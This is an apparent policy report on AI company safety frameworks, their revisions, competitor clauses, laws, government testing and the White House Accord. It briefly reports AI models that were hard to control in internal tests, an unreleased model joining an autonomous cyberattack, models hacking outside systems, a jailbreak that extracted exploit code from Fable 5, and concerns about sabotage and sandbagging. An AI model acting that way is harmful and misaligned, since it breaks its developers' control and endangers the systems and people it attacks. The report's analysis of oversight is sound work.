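Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies can safely release their strongest models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to stop training new models or keep future ones for internal use.

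Anthropic's staff make heavy use of an unreleased model, Model 2, for coding, agentic work and generating data. In August, the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, so this was not necessarily a safety decision. But Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, and the company could benefit from it without selling it.

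A company that keeps a model internal can avoid much of the public part of review, because without a launch there is no obvious date for publishing a system card or running outside tests. A company can still be open about such models. Anthropic published a full system card for Mythos Preview without offering the model to the public, and it discussed Model 2 in its August risk report.

Restricting a model to internal use reduces one major risk, misuse by outsiders. It would have prevented most of the harm that Anthropic feared from Mythos Preview, although someone could still steal the model. It does much less to reduce the risk from a model that acts against instructions. Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the Hugging Face attack alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous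 cyberattack* (2026).

Internal models may also have more opportunity to cause harm than public ones, because employees use them on the company's own code and research, sometimes with fewer safeguards. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, lists a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. If staff use a flawed model to generate training data, some of its flaws might also pass to models the company later sells.

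Price competition could make internal use more attractive. If a company can use the same chips either to earn $50 million a week from customers or to do research it values at $40 million, it will serve the customers. If a price war cuts those earnings to $30 million, it will do better to keep the chips for research. A company that needs revenue to pay for its next model can't reserve everything for internal use, but it could sell older models and keep the best one for itself.

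A company could also sell what its internal model produces. Mills describes a proposal to offer products for businesses, science and mathematics while companies keep their most powerful models internal. An Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model. Customers would find it much harder to check a large program for a hidden flaw, and they would have no system card for the model that wrote it.

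Companies have also begun to review models before using them internally. Anthropic delayed wide internal use of Mythos Preview for a 24-hour alignment review, the first time it had done this, and OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. These checks come early enough to prevent harm inside the company, but outsiders see little of them unless the company publishes the results or lets in an assessor such as METR.

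## How written safety commitments have been revised

AI companies have revised their safety frameworks repeatedly since 2023. In general, they now promise to disclose more but make fewer commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or abandoned a pause commitment.

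The table compares each new version from Anthropic and OpenAI with the one before it, on the five layers of review. A change is "stronger" if it requires the company to do more or act sooner, "weaker" if it requires the company to do less or lets it act later, and "mixed" if it does both and neither clearly dominates. The "tests" layer includes the dangers a company must assess and the thresholds it uses. The "power to delay" layer includes the safeguards a company must have in place, because a release would be held up if they were missing. The codes do not account for the company's reasons for a change or its conduct.

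| Version | Tests | Depth | Outside access | Publication | Power to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Mixed | Weaker | Stronger | Stronger | Weaker |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 31, 2025 | Mixed | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| OpenAI 2, April 15, 2025 | Mixed | Weaker | Weaker | Neutral | Weaker |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 14, 2025 | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Weaker |
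| Anthropic 3.0, February 24, 2026 | Mixed | Mixed | Stronger | Stronger | Weaker |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2, 2026 | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 29, 2026 | Neutral | Neutral | Stronger | Neutral | Neutral |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 26, 2026 | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Weaker | Neutral | Neutral | Mixed | Neutral |

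Every "stronger" is under outside access or publication. No revision gave reviewers more power to delay a release.

### Anthropic before 2026

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

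Version 2.0 made the exception much broader. According to GovAI, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Ordinary competition in the AI industry could meet that condition in any given year. The exception was in a footnote, and many people continued to believe that the pledge was binding. GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting them.

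The same revision loosened the rules for testing. Anthropic had promised a full round of tests every three months and a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. It extended the interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it had fallen short of the first policy:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
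- It replaced the specified autonomy tasks without updating the policy.
- It left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of its tests.
- It did not design the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that none of the four cases had made its models meaningfully less safe, and that the three-month deadline had encouraged rushed work. Both claims are plausible, but in three of the cases Anthropic responded at least partly by changing the rule.

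Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. Version 2.2 narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that jailbreaks were a likelier route to biological misuse. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made the change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

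### Version 3.0 and what followed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that language and separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved protection against theft by governments to the recommendations.

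Anthropic also replaced its two thresholds for automated AI research with one, set at roughly the level of the higher. It had promised to write a detailed case at the lower threshold explaining how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models, but it no longer has to. The policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, but it now covers sabotage by misaligned models.

In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports assess the company's overall risk and its reasons for going ahead, and can cover models that only staff use. It also started a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it doesn't treat as binding. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It promised to keep its existing security and its filters and access controls against biological and chemical weapons, whatever rivals do.

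Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could often no longer show whether a model was safe or dangerous. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but they take so long that stronger models are available before they end. Anthropic also thought that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company could not build the strongest safeguards alone. For instance, researchers at RAND, a think tank, consider security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan was blunter about competition, telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

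Most of the later revisions were small. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it could still choose to pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 adjusted the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons but did not clearly make it stricter or looser.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made a more important change to the threshold for automated research. A model now meets it through faster progress only if AI's overall capabilities are improving, or will soon improve, at twice the earlier rate. If AI tools double the pace of research while a chip shortage halves it, overall progress is unchanged and the threshold isn't met. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, not merely useful tools, but fewer situations now count as crossing the threshold. Version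 3.4 also cut the required recipients of the full Risk Report from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees, but it required Anthropic to disclose when it removes something from the public version.

Four months later, Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, in a securities filing on November 10, the company based the decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

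This will be the first real test of what version 3.0 changed. The old policy would have required much stronger security for a model at this level, and a pause if that security wasn't ready. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must pursue its security and monitoring projects, report on them, and get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such a model. It must delay the model only if certain conditions about its competitors hold.

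Anthropic has since gone further than the policy requires. On November 30, its CEO announced a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model to improve later ones, and a training delay of at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

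These steps are stricter than anything the company wrote into its policy in 2026, but they are also easier to reverse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the CEO says only that he hopes to formalize them (Amodei, 2026). He wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic is therefore willing to wait alone for a sixth to a quarter as long as it thinks everyone should. This gives a rough idea of how much competition limits a voluntary promise, even at a company that wants to slow down.

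### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI replaced its December 2023 framework in April 2025. The change was smaller than Fortune (2025) made it sound. Fortune reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones with suitable precautions. But OpenAI's original rating measured the risk that remained after safeguards, so the company could already have released a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards worked well enough.

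The loss of independent auditing was more serious. In 2023, OpenAI promised that qualified outsiders would audit its test results, but the new framework leaves this to OpenAI's discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison of the two versions, calls the new wording weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored the original promise. OpenAI also dropped its pledge to test versions of each model that it had specially trained for misuse.

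In other respects, OpenAI widened the framework. It now covers the danger that a misaligned model might cause harm while staff use it inside the company, which the 2023 version addressed in one sentence. OpenAI also started researching other dangers, such as models deliberately underperforming on tests. It moved nuclear and radiological risks into this research category and removed persuasion from the framework.

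Coders could reasonably disagree about how to code the removal of persuasion from OpenAI's framework. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects to the removal, while the comparison of the two versions endorses it. The table codes OpenAI's tests as mixed, and that code would be the same if persuasion were left out.

The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026 would probably make the framework stricter, because the company wants it to include broader monitoring and stronger evidence of alignment during training. The announcement doesn't mention the passage about competitors.

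Less is documented about the other three companies. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. The February revision added deceptive models to the framework's list of dangers, but it also made the company's precautions depend on what other companies do. The September revision added harmful manipulation to the list. Meta published its framework in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that both companies had weakened or dropped a commitment to pause, but Axios doesn't give the dates or wording of the changes.

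xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a final framework that August. The reviewers did not name it among the companies that had weakened a pause commitment, though they gave it a failing grade overall. A company that never made a strong promise can't break it, so a clean record of revisions doesn't necessarily mean a good framework.

### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause makes a company's safety requirements depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's clause, described in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), applies if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI then "may adjust" its own requirements, but only if it meets four conditions:

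- It rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has changed.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

| Company and date | What rivals do | What the company may or must do | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Bring the world close to catastrophe | May loosen its restrictions | Extreme emergencies only |
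| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a threshold, or nearly pass it, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards | Must make the case for US regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar precautions | May not adopt its own | No set procedure |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements | The four conditions above |
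| Anthropic, February 2026 | Prove that their own models are safe, or fall far behind | Must match them, or delay | Needs strong evidence about rivals |

Meta promised in its 2025 framework to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" creates a similar exception for competition without a separate clause, because a model doesn't uniquely enable a catastrophe if a rival already sells an equally dangerous one.

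OpenAI's clause has more detailed restrictions than any other clause that lets a company lower its standards. The fourth condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but OpenAI's minimum standard still depends on how careful that company is. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. Lowering OpenAI's rate to 60% would still meet the fourth condition. Only the third condition might prevent such a large cut, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

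OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause by December 2026, and its policy would require it to acknowledge doing so publicly. It instead tightened its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. However, a rival may already have met the conditions for invoking the clause, since open-weight models are not far behind those that OpenAI rates High in biology, and several of their makers publish no dangerous-capability tests. Cheap open-weight models could therefore weaken review by giving OpenAI a reason to relax its rules, as well as by taking its customers.

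*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* defends the clause, arguing that it could make OpenAI more willing to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Without it, a company under pressure might declare its safeguards sufficient. The paper also expresses doubt that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rival.

Anthropic's 2026 clause works in the opposite direction, with the company starting with fewer obligations and taking on more if its competitors' behavior makes that less of a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic must, if necessary, delay a model above the automated research threshold when it is clearly ahead and no rival will soon have such a model. It must also do so when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can show that the risk is contained.

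Neither situation is likely at present. Lotz reports that Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even Anthropic's own report didn't fully satisfy METR on misalignment, so Anthropic is unlikely to have strong evidence that all of its rivals are safe. A single careless competitor is enough to prevent the second situation. Anthropic also promised to try to match any better safeguard that a rival introduces at a similar cost, but it doesn't have to delay a release to do so.

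### Honest revision or moving the goalposts

GovAI thinks Anthropic had three options in February 2026. It could have kept the pledge, paused when its safeguards fell short, and fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the footnote to avoid pausing. Or it could have dropped the pledge, explained why and offered something else. GovAI's researchers initially disliked the third option but came to prefer it, because they thought a pledge Anthropic wouldn't honor was worse than an honest policy.

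They still had reservations. They thought Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use its decision as an excuse. Anthropic would also mostly be judging its own progress. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher. They described the changes at all four companies as "moving the goalposts" and argued that the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios notes that the panel's researchers and advocates were already very worried about advanced AI, and that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action.

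The two sides disagree mainly about how useful the old pledge was. GovAI's researchers had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought little was lost. But a pledge can be useful even if the company would probably break it, because breaking it is public and embarrassing. According to Semafor, a member of Anthropic's board defended the change by arguing against "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But people bind themselves in this way because they expect to be tempted, and a company that is losing customers to a rival will be tempted to break its pledge.

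The best argument for dropping the pledge is that it gave Anthropic's staff an incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one meant a costly pause. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its lower threshold for automated research, but admitted that this was getting harder to establish and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it removed that threshold. In November, when the consequences of meeting a threshold were much lighter, it declared that it had met a higher one. This pattern fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because Anthropic's models also improved a great deal over those nine months.

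Anthropic has made some progress on what it offered in exchange. By April it had launched its planned research projects on stronger security. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also built an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months ahead of schedule. These improvements are useful but don't replace a promise to stop, and Anthropic both chose the goals and graded itself on them.

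GovAI makes a good case that Anthropic's new policy describes the company's intentions more accurately than the old one did, but the critics are right that it constrains the company less. Before February 2026, a safety researcher at Anthropic could argue that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would break a public promise, unless the company used the footnote. Now she would usually have to argue that the release was a bad idea.

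### How well companies keep voluntary promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their promises to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study relies on what companies disclose, so a company that keeps good security measures secret also scores badly. The low security scores are therefore weaker evidence of broken promises than they seem.

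Signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, all of them among the twenty signatories, so 60% had complied ten months after the deadline. The signatories had also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Only eight of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting development, so at most 40% of the signatories had put that part of the promise in writing. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework is also hard to reconcile with the commitment not to develop or deploy such models.

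METR's count covers what companies wrote, not whether they follow it. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review of its compliance with the main procedures roughly once a year, but that review doesn't cover whether the company's decisions were sound.

### Weakenings per company-year

The next table counts how often the five companies weakened their frameworks, from each company's first published framework through December 5, 2026. For xAI, the count starts with the final version. An event is a new version that is weaker on at least one layer, even if it is stronger on others. Google DeepMind's event is its competitor clause of February 2025. Meta's is the undated change that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers identified.

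| Company | Company-years | Versions weaker on any layer | Versions weaker on power to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.2 | 4 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11.9 | 7 | 6 |

By the broad count, companies weakened their written safety commitments about 0.59 times per company-year, or once every 20 months at a typical company. They weakened the power to delay about 0.50 times per company-year.

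These rates depend heavily on Anthropic, which accounts for four of the seven events. It publishes a detailed list of changes and revises its policy often, so its weakenings are easier to find. Without Anthropic, the broad rate falls to about 0.35. If only Anthropic's two narrowest changes, versions 2.2 and 3.4, are left out, the rate is 0.42. Counting any weakenings missed at the other companies would raise the rate.

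A forecast about pause commitments alone should count each company once, and include its years only until its commitment weakens. Four of the five companies have weakened theirs. If Anthropic did so in February 2026, OpenAI in April 2025, and the other two no later than June 2026, there were at most 8.4 company-years at risk, which gives a rate of at least 0.47 weakenings per company-year. But most of these companies now have less left to weaken, so the rate may not apply to the next few years.

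None of the dated weakenings came after the price cuts that began on July 30, 2026. Even if there really were none, we could infer little about the effect of the price war, because the period since then covers only about 1.8 company-years across the five companies. At the broad rate, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of no weakenings in that time.

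## Laws, government testing and industry agreements

A company can rewrite its own promises, so whether safety review lasts depends partly on what outsiders can require. The laws in force in December 2026 do more to make companies publish reports than to make them test well. In June, the US government used export controls to take a model off the market within hours, but those controls contain no standard for how safe a model has to be. The safety agreement that six companies signed at the White House in September gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a release.

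| Outside force | Layers of review it protects | Who enforces it | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publication, plus any testing a company's framework promises | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
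| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Tests, depth and outside access | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| US testing agreements | Outside access | Nobody | None | Voluntary |
| US export controls | Power to delay | Commerce Department | Fines, and prison for willful violations | Used against one company in June 2026 |
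| White House Accord | Outside access and board oversight | Nobody | None | First deadlines on December 31 |

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 provides for audits, but only from 2028.

### What the laws require

Most of the duties in California's Senate Bill 53 fall on developers that have used more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and describe how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. But the law sets no minimum testing time, and a developer that used no outside evaluators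 can comply by saying so.

New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines by 90% and brought the law close to California's.

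The EU's rules are the only ones in the table that deal directly with the quality of testing. Under the AI Act, companies must evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models and reduce any systemic risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give their evaluators adequate time, computing power and access to the model, and to bring in qualified independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter. Meta refused to sign the Code, so it has to find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

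A company can skip independent evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Both exceptions could apply often, since many recent releases are small upgrades and outside testers are scarce. A company could also argue that two or three weeks is "adequate" time, since that is now the longest window its rivals report.

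The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model that is already on sale, but it doesn't approve models in advance. It is the only regulator in the table with an explicit power over releases on safety grounds.

The American state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could also override them with a federal law, which might be weaker or stronger.

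### Following a framework and testing well

Halden, the fictional company that rushed its review to meet a launch date, would probably have complied with California's law. It published its system card on time, listed every test and disclosed that a government institute had taken part. Postponing expert testing until after launch broke no rule unless Halden's framework had promised that testing before release. Under the EU Code, Halden would at least have had to argue that four days gave the institute enough time.

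Such a law gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. If Halden promises "ten days of expert testing before every major release" and allows only nine, it breaks the law, but it could hardly do so if it had promised "expert testing where appropriate". OpenAI keeps its legal framework separate from the more demanding Preparedness Framework, which is consistent with this incentive, though the company may also have wanted a document that matched the wording of the law.

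An early dispute shows how much the wording matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model and that OpenAI lacked them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Because the dispute was about what OpenAI had promised, neither side needed to show whether the model was safe.

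The fines are also small. If a new model adds 5% to Anthropic's revenue of roughly $65 billion a year, it brings in $1 million, the amount of the California fine, in under three hours. The largest European fine, at 3% of the same revenue, would be almost $2 billion, or about 31 weeks of the model's revenue. The California fine alone would not stop a company from launching a week early, but the company might still obey the law to avoid publicity and an investigation, which could cost it more than the fine.

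Audits like those planned in Illinois could make it harder for a lab to violate its safety framework unnoticed. They would do less about a weak framework, unless the auditors can also judge the quality of the tests.

### US government testing before release

The US government tests models through a small center in the Commerce Department, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them about a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Under the agreements, companies supply versions of their models with few or no guardrails. A task force from several agencies, including the Defense and Energy departments, looks for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Companies take part voluntarily, and the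 government has not disclosed the agreements' terms.

At the time, the White House was considering an order that would make government approval compulsory. The order Trump signed on June 2, the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), instead directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. It states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

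The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, based on their hacking ability. A company can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The 30-day maximum is longer than any access window that OpenAI or Google DeepMind reported for their spring models, but a company can give less time. The framework would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

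Outsiders can't check how the framework works, because the government has kept it confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organized by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others, 28 organizations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. They ranged from Public Citizen, on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, on the right. They accepted that security might require keeping some parts secret, but not the standards or the basic procedure.

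### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, it received a government export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

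The concern came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that every other model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but others could easily check the claim.

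Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. The government's testing center examined the old and new safeguards, and its researchers considered both extremely strong, according to Anthropic. On June 26 the Commerce Department let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. In a post quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

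So the government in practice approved a release, less than a month after an order that disclaimed any requirement for such approval. The episode was a poor safety review. The government and the UK institute had both helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the decision to stop the model came three days after the launch. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and the Pentagon and the National Security Agency also had to agree before Fable could return, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

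The suspension was still a far stronger threat than a fine. If a new model adds 5% to revenue, 18 days without Fable would have cost Anthropic about $160 million at its July revenue. Companies have a strong incentive to satisfy government testers beforehand if they could otherwise lose a product overnight. After the suspension, Anthropic promised the government early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, as well as staff to work alongside the testers and computing power for their research.

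OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, GPT-5.6, offering it only to a small group of approved customers on June 26 before releasing it more widely in July. Axios describes the limited preview as a response to a government request, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls it government-mandated. Two weeks after the Fable order, OpenAI may not have seen much difference between a request and an order. It complied but said publicly that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept good tools from customers and from people defending against cyberattacks.

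Both companies wanted fixed rules in place of case-by-case decisions. Fixed rules would also make it easier to tell whether a decision was about safety. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organizations access to Mythos Preview. It cited national security, but it was also worried that Anthropic wouldn't have enough computing power left to serve the government. Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon at the time. A government with this much discretion can hold back a dangerous model, but it can also punish a company it dislikes or let a favored company's model through.

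### The testing center's independence

That discretion is more worrying if the people who test the models answer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on November 8, cited two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally.

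Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but other signs of weakness are easier to confirm. The center had no permanent leader in November. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center's budget is $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and less than half of the deliberately high guess for what one company would spend on a three-week review.

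The center has also stopped publishing its results, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In December 2024 its predecessor published its findings on OpenAI's o1 thirteen days after the model's release. Without such reports, outsiders can't tell whether the center found a problem or whether anyone acted on it.

Some people think a closer link to the White House could help the center by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. It might also make companies more likely to listen. But an official who reports to the president's staff will find it harder to publish a finding that embarrasses a company the president has just praised.

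### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, they agreed to have four layers of control:

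- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The Accord covers training as well as release, which improves on a review that begins when the model is finished. It also covers models that break into other systems, as several companies' models had done that summer. But it has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves.

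Under the Accord, nobody outside a company can stop a release. The auditor assesses the controls and reports to the board committee, which could presumably press management to delay a launch. OpenAI's board committee can already reverse a release decision, so the Accord adds little there. It could matter more at a company where safety staff can't easily reach the board. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An auditor with direct access to the board might have made those warnings harder to ignore.

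The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published a schedule. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed that by December 31 it would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company aims to hold a board committee meeting by the same date to review compliance.

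The auditors will therefore start work before the companies have set the standards to audit against. They could help make the standards stricter, but they could also end up checking whatever each company finds convenient. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every date on the schedule and release several models before its auditor reports.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord also doesn't define what qualifications an auditor needs, what makes one independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, give it a narrow set of questions and publish the favorable answer. Desai's company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the Accord does leave these points undefined.

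### Agreeing to slow down

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of a slower pace, called the Accord only "a start". He wants a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every frontier company. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI will delay going public until it can "make confident safety decisions". Delaying the listing relieves some pressure from investors but doesn't commit OpenAI to delaying any release.

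Even if most companies would prefer to slow down together, agreeing to do so could be illegal in the US. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals not to launch new products before a certain date looks a lot like an agreement to limit supply.

Good intentions are a weak defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. Without deciding whether that was true, the Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, so the society couldn't defend its rule by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed not to race would be making almost the same argument. Encouragement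 from the White House wouldn't necessarily protect them either, since the Court held in 1940 that informal approval by government officials gives no immunity.

Companies have much more freedom to agree on how to test. Suppose five labs adopt the same virology test and publish their scores. Each can still launch when it likes, and customers can compare the results, so a court would probably see a benefit to competition. If the labs also agree that nobody will launch until an outside tester has had 30 days with the model, the legal risk rises because the agreement controls timing. If they agree to release only two models a year, the legal risk becomes severe.

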